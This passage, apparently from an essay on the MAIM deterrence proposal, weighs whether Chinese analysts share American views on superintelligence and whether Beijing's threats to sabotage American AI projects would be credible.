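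It is also unclear what Chinese analysts think of MAIM. The arguments above come mostly from American writers, who have to guess how Beijing would reason. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts understand the strategic importance of AI as well as Americans do. Delaney is less sure, because influential people in China seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet appear bent on racing towards it. If China's leaders shared these doubts, they would have little reason to threaten American data centres, and Washington would have little to fear from continuing. If Beijing changed its mind only when an American project was close to success, it would have to decide quickly whether to sabotage the project or accept it, and it would have given no earlier warnings to make its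 threat believable.
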